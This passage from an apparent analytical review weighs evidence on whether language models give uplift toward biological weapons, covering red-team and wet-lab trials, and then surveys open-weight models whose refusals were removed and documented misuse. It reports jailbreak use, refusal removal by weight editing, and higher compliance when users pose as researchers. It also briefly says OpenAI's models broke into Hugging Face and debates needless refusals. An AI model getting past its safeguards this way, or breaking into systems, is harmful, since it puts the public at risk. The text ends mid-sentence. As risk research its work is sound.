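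Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and for operational feasibility (O). Mouton and colleagues combined the scores into a measure of viability, V = √(B × O), which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. One team's plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, so its viability was 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of 2.9.

| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
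|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

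The data support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Applying the formula above to the published scores gives a standard error of about 0.46 and a 95% interval from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, which rules out a huge benefit but not a moderate one.

Both models could also refuse requests. Model A refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google. Model B answered more readily, but one team needed four or five attempts to get some answers, and others had to check its answers. The result is therefore poor evidence of what a model without refusals would have added.

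Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams in one of the scenarios. Two had a model but little knowledge of biology or of language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. The third team, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking but lacked biological and operational experience, produced the best plan. Its score of 5.24 is somewhat inflated, because it had fewer judges and skipped the panel discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, it appears that this team did well on the biology by reading academic papers carefully, and that jailbreaking made no difference. This is the study's best evidence for the view that a patient reader can find the material anyway, although the plan still had several flaws.

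OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger study of people working alone. It involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI chose half of each group at random to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The graders, who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4, marked the answers out of 10.

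GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. The experts used a research version that didn't refuse, while the students used the ordinary version. The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions or because their model answered more of them. Giving both versions to both groups would have separated these explanations.

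OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores had a standard deviation of two points, for instance, that would be 1.6 points, nearly double what the experts gained.

Some of the other results support the availability argument. GPT-4 didn't save people time or make the tasks feel easier, and OpenAI noted that participants found step-by-step papers on quite dangerous agents more easily than it had expected. Answers written with GPT-4 were more complete, but OpenAI suspected this was partly because models write at length, whereas people don't always write down everything they find.

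Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either study as conclusive. RAND itself soon published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They didn't show how the same users would have done with a search engine, so their paper doesn't settle the marginal risk either.

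### Beginners with the models of 2025

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did one long programming or design task, either with models or without.

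Participants in the model condition could use several leading models together, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. Participants worked on eight sets of tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Models helped on seven of the eight sets, and overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so with p₁ as accuracy with models and p₀ as accuracy without:

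odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, about three and a half times as high. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. The improvement is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but beginners with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The tests were hard, and several required people to identify every correct statement in a list.

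| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The exception is the virology design task, for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper. They suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because nobody had to find the paper. If so, models help a good deal with finding the right source, a step people tend to take for granted when they say that information was available anyway. However, an analysis of participants' written answers suggested that correcting major errors mattered more than gathering information. The task also had faults, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by models.

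#### Comparison with experts and with models alone

On four of the sets, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who used the internet but no models. Beginners with models beat these experts on three, including virology troubleshooting (27.7% against 22.2%) and human pathogens (41.3% against 31.0%). The experts did better in molecular biology (32.5% against 25.3%). However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. They might have scored higher with more time, and presumably would have with models.

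The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. In molecular biology, for example, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as the beginners with models. About 83% of the people with models tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. In the 2023 hackathon, two years earlier, people had by contrast wasted time by trusting the model. A trial with people who are new to these tools may therefore underestimate what a practised user could get from them.

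Beginners were also overconfident in their answers. When those using models said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without models. Someone who feels certain has little reason to check, and unchecked errors matter more in a long project than in a test.

#### How much the refusals got in the way

The participants with models used ordinary ones that could refuse, yet 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use. That goes further than the evidence, because they inferred the figure from what participants happened to write, and the tasks were test questions that a biology student might ask. A model that answers such questions may still refuse to help with an openly stated plan to hurt people.

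The result supports the hackathon's critics on one point, since beginners got a lot of help with biology from models that still had their refusals. For questions that look innocent, removing refusals may add little to what a closed model already provides.

The trial has other weaknesses. Ten people answered all the written questions, so their habits may have influenced the results. Everyone knew whether they had models, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few participants also found some of the full questions online, and Zhang and colleagues had to trust them not to look at the answers. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they probably can't explain a gap as large as that between 10% and 41%.

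### Anthropic's trials with experts

Anthropic has run trials with its own models before releasing them. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trials by six other developers, but it omitted OpenAI's 2024 study. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with beginners showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

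Experts need less help than beginners, so a model may make success possible for them first. In a 2025 trial, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported two more trials, using Claude Mythos Preview. Participants wrote a virology protocol in one and a plan in a catastrophic scenario in the other. Experts with Claude averaged 64% of the available marks on the protocol, against 37% for experts with only the internet. This difference was statistically significant, unlike those in the 2024 studies, although only 33 people took part.

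*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card, adds that protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page, gives a figure of 11.6 for the internet-only group. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but did worse, so a difference of about one failure between models may reflect who took part more than which model they used.

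Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophic scenario, the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. But a steady fall in errors can lead to a sudden rise in successes. If errors occurred independently, an average of 6.6 per protocol would leave about 0.14% of protocols error-free, and an average of 4.3 would leave about 1.4%, ten times as many. Real errors aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate why the lack of a complete protocol is less reassuring than it sounds.

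Anthropic has since become more worried. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 remained below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, urged Anthropic to run more evaluations with people. MCNAIR noted that Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, so the review concentrates on whether the model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

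### An automated search as the baseline

Trials with people are too slow to repeat for every new model. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, tried a faster comparison in a pilot for its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It sent requests for help with terrorist activity to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and collected nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single question with no follow-up and no jailbreak.

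For the baseline, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person might find in a comparable time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added to that baseline. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available. Tech Against Terrorism judged that nine models had given accurate instructions that someone could act on.

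A model needs only one such answer to be counted, so a small rate of grading errors could account for many of the 15. Suppose each model gave 20 answers about these weapons, and the graders wrongly credited 5% of them with beating the search. Each model would then have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being wrongly credited at least once, so about 17 of the 27 models would appear to exceed the baseline even if none did. The share of answers that beat the search would be more informative than the number of models with at least one such answer.

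The comparison also depends on how well the automated agent searches. An agent that stops searching early, or can't get into a library, makes every model look more helpful. Because no people took part, the pilot can't show whether a reader would have understood the answers or noticed the mistakes. The pilot measures what a model offers beyond one particular search, whereas the trials by OpenAI and by Zhang and colleagues measured what people managed to do with a model.

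The pilot provides better evidence about when models refuse. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and the technical content was the same. In 15% of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it.

Refusals had already been removed from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are too few for a precise comparison with the rest, but as a rough estimate, removing refusals would get someone willing to pose as a researcher about twice as many answers, and someone who openly states a harmful purpose five or six times as many.

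## Laboratory trials with beginners

Carrying out even the best written plan in a laboratory takes a lot of tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay from SecureBio, points out that "tacit knowledge" covers different kinds of know-how. People could write some of it down but rarely do. Some is physical skill, like a steady hand, and some belongs to a team whose members each know part of the job. A model may well help with the first kind, since a few people have probably written it down in a forum post or a footnote, but it can do much less about a lack of physical skill.

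If lack of practice is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, removing a model's refusals would add little risk from beginners, because neither a website nor a model that answers every request can give them that practice. This would be true even if the model told them things they couldn't have found elsewhere, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the knowledge was already available.

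### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this so far. In summer 2025, the research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial comes fairly close to showing what a beginner gets from a compliant model.

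Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks were core steps that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a low-risk virus that can't replicate by itself. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

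| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner. Even there, the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full groups. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without.

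Beginners who used models in the trial by Zhang and colleagues answered more than three times as many written questions correctly as those who didn't, but there was no difference that large in laboratory work.

### Why nine successes settle so little

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so luck could easily have affected the comparison. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have affected the result.

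The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that about 19% of people would finish without models and 40% with them. Far fewer finished, which made the trial much too small. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.5%, it would still miss the effect about one time in four.

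The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. An increase that large would be serious if many beginners were trying. The trial does make a very large improvement unlikely, such as the 21-percentage-point rise (from 19% to 40%) that the researchers had planned for, or the still larger multiples that some people feared.

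Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical analysis. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models help at all. They designed this analysis after the trial because the planned one had so few successes to work with, so it deserves less weight than a preplanned result.

The model group also showed signs of faster progress. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. In a further analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability that models helped was between 81% and 96%, depending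 on the task. The eight-week limit was artificial, and someone working without a deadline might turn a head start into a success or might just get stuck at the same place a little sooner.

#### What forecasters had expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked a total of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

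The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. That is a small change for such a surprising result, but it seems about right because the trial left so many questions unanswered. When asked to imagine that a future trial found five times as many successes with models as without, they raised their estimate to 0.7%. They evidently thought that a lack of laboratory skill was one obstacle for an attacker, but not the only one.

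#### Two smaller pieces of evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each attempted a standard, harmless procedure lasting about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

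The pilot's final count is unclear. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper gives a total of three for the other group, but describes only one success at the first attempt and one more at the second. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot can't show what people would have achieved alone.

The pilot is more useful for what the staff observed as people worked. In an early version, volunteers using a model that could see and talk kept getting instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The model in the final version didn't seem to make this mistake, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on describing how models help or hinder people, because people vary too much for significance tests to be worthwhile. That is sensible advice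 for a study of ten people, but measuring the size of the uplift still requires a big trial.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives more encouraging results for the models. In the institute's internal studies, beginners with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no numbers for these studies and no comparison with people who had only the internet. The link with heavier use may just mean that keener participants asked more questions. Active Site found no significant link between use and success in the cell-growing task.

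### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

The low completion rates may reflect the difficulty of hands-on work, but they may also reflect bad answers from the models. Nearly everyone failed despite having some of the best models in the world for eight weeks, which looked like good evidence that hands-on work was the obstacle. However, Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, says in the article *Bio hazards* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

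Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out how often this mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task, which only 12 of the 77 participants with access to models completed. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right components from a set and pick a suitable method. This is desk work, so a good model should be able to help with it.

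In the original analysis, 56 people passed this stage because they had asked for the right components. Many had also asked for several wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that they often used those. The reanalysis therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

| People in the model group | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 77 | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
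| Had the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a method that could work | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Some failures that seemed to come from poor lab technique were due to unworkable plans. On the original count, 44 of the 56 people with the right components failed (79%). On the new count, only 29 people started lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 17 of them failed (59%). Another 31 had asked for materials but used a plan that could not have succeeded however skilled they were.

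More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed, so lack of practice remains an obstacle. But it explains much less of the failure in this task than the original figures suggested. More people failed with a bad plan than with a workable one, and a better model could prevent bad plans.

#### How far the reanalysis goes

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate at the hands-on stage could be "as high as 41%", which is 12 out of 29. If all 60 people who asked for materials had come with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number would probably have been lower, because the people who got the plan right may well have been more careful or more able than the rest, and so better at the lab work too. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

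Counting only the last attempt could also make planning look like a bigger problem than it was. Someone might have started with the right components, failed because of poor technique, blamed the plan and switched to a worse one. The reanalysis would count this as a planning failure, even though the original cause was poor technique.

The researchers chose this stage after the trial, partly because they expected models to be able to help with it. It is part of one of the three tasks in the core sequence, and the other two may depend more on technique. The researchers' counts cover only the model group, so they don't provide a new estimate of uplift. The internet-only group did about as well at the task (18% against the model group's 16%), which suggests that its participants had similar trouble choosing a plan. If so, a model that chose correctly could give its users a real advantage.

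Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models choose better. They found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handled badly worded questions much better than the mid-2025 models had. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This seems reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and only another trial can measure how many more beginners would succeed with it.

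OpenAI has begun testing models on another task that a struggling beginner might want help with, interpreting raw experimental data. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks of this kind. Everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built around the tidy charts in published papers may miss. A model that can interpret such results could tell a beginner that something has gone wrong, as an experienced colleague does.

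#### How people used the models

Part of the problem may be how people used the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether an experiment looks right. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think that the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

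According to a post by one of the trial's authors on the website of the AI evaluator METR (2026), such trials may understate what a model can do in practice. Many participants are slow to learn to use the model, and other people may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Active Site gave all participants only four hours of training.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and nobody had to combine the steps into a single project. But participants couldn't email an expert or post a question on a forum, as a real attacker with a cover story might.

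### How long it takes to learn the skills

Scholars who regard tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier draw partly on history. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University, collected oral histories from people who had worked in cold-war bioweapons programmes and wrote a book on the barriers they met. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* covers the difficulties and failures of well-resourced state programmes. If organisations with money, buildings and trained staff struggled, it's hard to see how a chatbot could enable a lone beginner to succeed.

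She also argues in *Bio hazards* that uplift itself has a problem, because people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The Active Site trial partly supports this, since many participants took components to the bench that could never have worked. But the problem shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, because a beginner who can't tell good advice from bad can still do well if nearly all of it is good.

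In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from hands-on mentorship and not from reading. Better answers from a model wouldn't help people much in acquiring either.

In SecureBio's October 2026 essay, Jia and colleagues take the other side. They argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn, which makes a series of smaller obstacles look like a single large one.

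| Skill | Time to learn it, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but contend that the simplest way to cause harm needs only the basic skills. Many people have these. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including some still at school, take part each year in an international competition to engineer biological systems.

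Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but not that they can learn it alone. Students have teachers, and Olvera argues that they succeed because of the teacher. The internet-only group in the Active Site trial is better evidence about learning alone, because its members had neither a teacher nor a model.

That group did well enough on single skills to support SecureBio. Within eight weeks, 78% passed the warm-up task and 55% succeeded at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But only 6.6% completed the whole core sequence, which supports the sceptics.

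The successes also seem to have clustered in a few people. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so completing the core sequence required success at both the DNA task and the virus task. If the two successes were unrelated, about 2.2% of the internet-only group would have managed both (18% × 12%). Three times that share did. The numbers are tiny, but this is what one would expect if a few people were unusually able or persistent. The risk may depend less on average beginners than on the best few in a hundred.

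The remaining disagreement is mostly about which skills a harmful outcome requires. A state that wants a dependable weapon needs much more than a person who would accept something crude, so the failures of state programmes may make the task look harder than it would be for an individual. SecureBio's claim that basic skills are enough is hard to check in public, since a convincing demonstration would be dangerous. The trial doesn't settle the disagreement, because producing a low-risk virus in a well-stocked laboratory is easier in some ways than anything an attacker would have to do.

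### Beginners or people with some training

Some people who work on biosecurity think that trials with beginners study the wrong group. Someone with a degree and some laboratory experience can already ask precise questions, notice a wrong answer and do most of the work. Such a person may lack only one or two things, which a model might supply. Those who hold this view expect people with some training to benefit first, so by the time a trial detects uplift among beginners, models will have been helping more dangerous people for a while. Past attackers weren't beginners either. Members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which pursued biological weapons, had scientific training.

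The usual reply is that beginners are far more numerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a biological weapon. A country of 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have biology doctorates, would then have 300 potential attackers in the whole population and 0.2 among those with doctorates. For the two groups to add equal harm, an attempt by someone with a doctorate would have to add 1,500 times as much expected harm as one by an average member of the public.

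That ratio is possible if a beginner's chance of success is close to zero with or without a model. The comparison also leaves out biology graduates, laboratory technicians and medical students, who are much more numerous than people with doctorates and much more skilled than beginners. This middle group may matter most, and we have learned the least about it from the trials.

The Active Site researchers found no significant difference in how much models helped people with more or less biology experience to grow cells. But nobody in the trial had much hands-on experience, so it couldn't show whether models help beginners and trained people differently. Written trials suggest that experts can gain a good deal from recent models, but by mid-2026 no one appears to have published a hands-on trial with experts or with people who have some training.

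A trial with experts doing new research would be harder to run. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define than for an established procedure, and that dangerous subjects need closer oversight. Money is a smaller problem. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of written biology questions, but it took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while participants were still working.

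METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial shows that a model helps people more than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. As METR acknowledges, this works only for releases a developer can reverse, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

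## Modified models in circulation and recorded misuse

Anyone can already download thousands of open-weight models with weakened or missing refusals. Researchers should therefore be able to study what people have done with these models as well as what they might do, but observing their use has been much harder than counting them.

### Counting the models

Most counts come from a single hosting platform and rely on the labels uploaders give their models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that more than 6,500 models there carried one of three such labels in July. In May, WYSU had reported over 6,000 models with just one of those labels, which refers to editing a model's weights directly instead of training it further.

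The most detailed count is an older one, from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025). Sokhansanj searched the platform's model names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms and found 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts.

| Source | Date of count | Basis | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU | 2024 | One label | about 600 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | One label | over 6,000 |
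| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Three labels | over 6,500 |

The lower figures for 2026 don't mean that such models became rarer, because Sokhansanj's terms included "unsafe" and "roleplay", and a model made for interactive fiction may still refuse dangerous requests. The tenfold rise in the use of a single label since 2024 is a better guide to the trend, though part of it may be due to a change in which method people prefer. The total also depends heavily on what counts as a separate model. A catalogue that also tracks compressed and repackaged versions lists more than 15,000.

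Counting modified models by label can give a total that is too high or too low. One company's July 2026 announcement describes two "uncensored" models that discuss topics the originals avoided but still refuse harmful requests. A count by label also misses models whose refusals eroded by accident during harmless fine-tuning, because their makers may not know it happened. It also leaves out copies on other sites and on private disks.

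To test whether the labels predicted compliance, Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%, so the label is informative but doesn't guarantee compliance. Bigger models were no more or less compliant than smaller ones.

He also checked how much the choice of judge affects such figures by rating 300 of the responses himself and comparing his ratings with those of five AI models. The best model agreed with him about compliance 99.7% of the time and the worst 68.3%.

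By September 2025 people had downloaded the modified models about 43 million times. One popular small model had 38 million downloads on its own, and the modified models made up less than half a percent of everything on the platform. Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of users, because someone who rents computers by the hour may download the same model every time, and someone who downloads a model once can pass it on to any number of people.

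Five accounts supplied 61% of the downloads, and 20 accounts supplied 86%. The platform could therefore make modified models much harder to find by acting against a few uploaders, at least until other people reposted the files. The most common size was about eight billion weights, small enough for a mid-range graphics card in a home computer. Most modified models are therefore much weaker than the best open ones, but by November 2026 Stokel-Walker had found modified versions of some of the most capable open-weight models as well.

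### Why people want them

Many of the reasons people give for using models without refusals are ordinary. The head of an AI security company told WYSU that these models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher said police might use one to simulate an attack. Several people on the social network X said they used theirs to make pornography.

Needless refusals hinder people who defend computer systems. When OpenAI's models broke into the hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff needed help analysing the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that during an emergency commercial models might refuse to examine malicious code, or flag the account of whoever submitted it. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the company used an open model instead. Delangue's business depends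 on open models, so he isn't a neutral witness. His example also supports open weights more than refusal removal, since a standard open model seems not to have refused.

Refusals can suppress legitimate speech too. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that when a widely used model refuses to criticise a government, every product built on it may suppress the same criticism, and users may never notice. The developer of a popular removal tool objects more broadly. He told WYSU that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful can use unrestricted models, those models would entrench their power.

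In September 2026, SC Media reported that a company had begun selling access to modified models for security testing, including offensive work. Its co-founder said he wanted defenders to move quickly by imitating attackers. A critic called such models "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Andy Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction helped make direct editing possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

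### What the platform allows

The platform's content policy bans material designed to damage or break into computer systems, and material that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy doesn't clearly cover a model that has merely lost its refusals, because such a model can be used for harmless tasks, such as writing a wedding speech, as well as for writing malicious code.

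A clause in Hugging Face's rules lets it act case by case against models outside the listed bans. ConductAtlas points out that the clause sets no criteria or procedure for doing so. The company explains in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that models are harder to moderate than static content because their risks depend on how people develop and deploy them.

In early October 2026 the platform took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader still had several other models there under labels such as "unrestricted", and other accounts still offered models they described as built for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write ransomware. The company didn't reply when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others.

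A rule about what a model is designed for depends largely on how its uploader describes it. An uploader can change the apparent purpose by deleting the word "offensive" from the title, without changing the model's weights. But a ban on all modified models would affect security testers and novelists as well as criminals, and would not remove copies that people already have.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving everybody a model with the refusals already removed. This difference affects marginal risk because ready-made models mainly help less skilled people, who may account for most of the added harm.

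### Image models

The clearest observed harm from modified open weights comes from image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Whether the information was already available does not matter here, because the harm lies in producing the image, and the model does that itself. Almost every attempt succeeds, so the amount of harm depends largely on the number of attempts.

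This is strong evidence that people will modify open weights for harmful purposes and that the results spread. It's weaker evidence about text models without refusals, because many modifications to image models add an ability, such as producing a particular person's likeness, and in other cases there was no safeguard to remove. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined image-editing models on the same hosting platform in 2026. Seven of the nine tools it tested produced fake nude images, including images of minors, without any attempt to get around a safeguard, according to the summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

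Unlike its policy on refusals, Hugging Face's policy on sexual images of real people is fairly clear, but models that break it have stayed up. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

Deletion has not worked well either. In May 2025 another site changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. By July, 404 Media had found about 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The European Union has since banned AI systems designed to make such images, and the ban also covers AI-generated child abuse material. It lets the authorities act against companies, but it is harder to enforce when one person sends a file to another.

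### Plots, attacks and other crimes

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of real cases of terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence in which people used AI as an operational assistant. In July 2026 it contained more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation.

Those totals don't separate modified models from ordinary ones. In the cases that journalists and researchers have described individually, the AI was usually a mainstream commercial chatbot:

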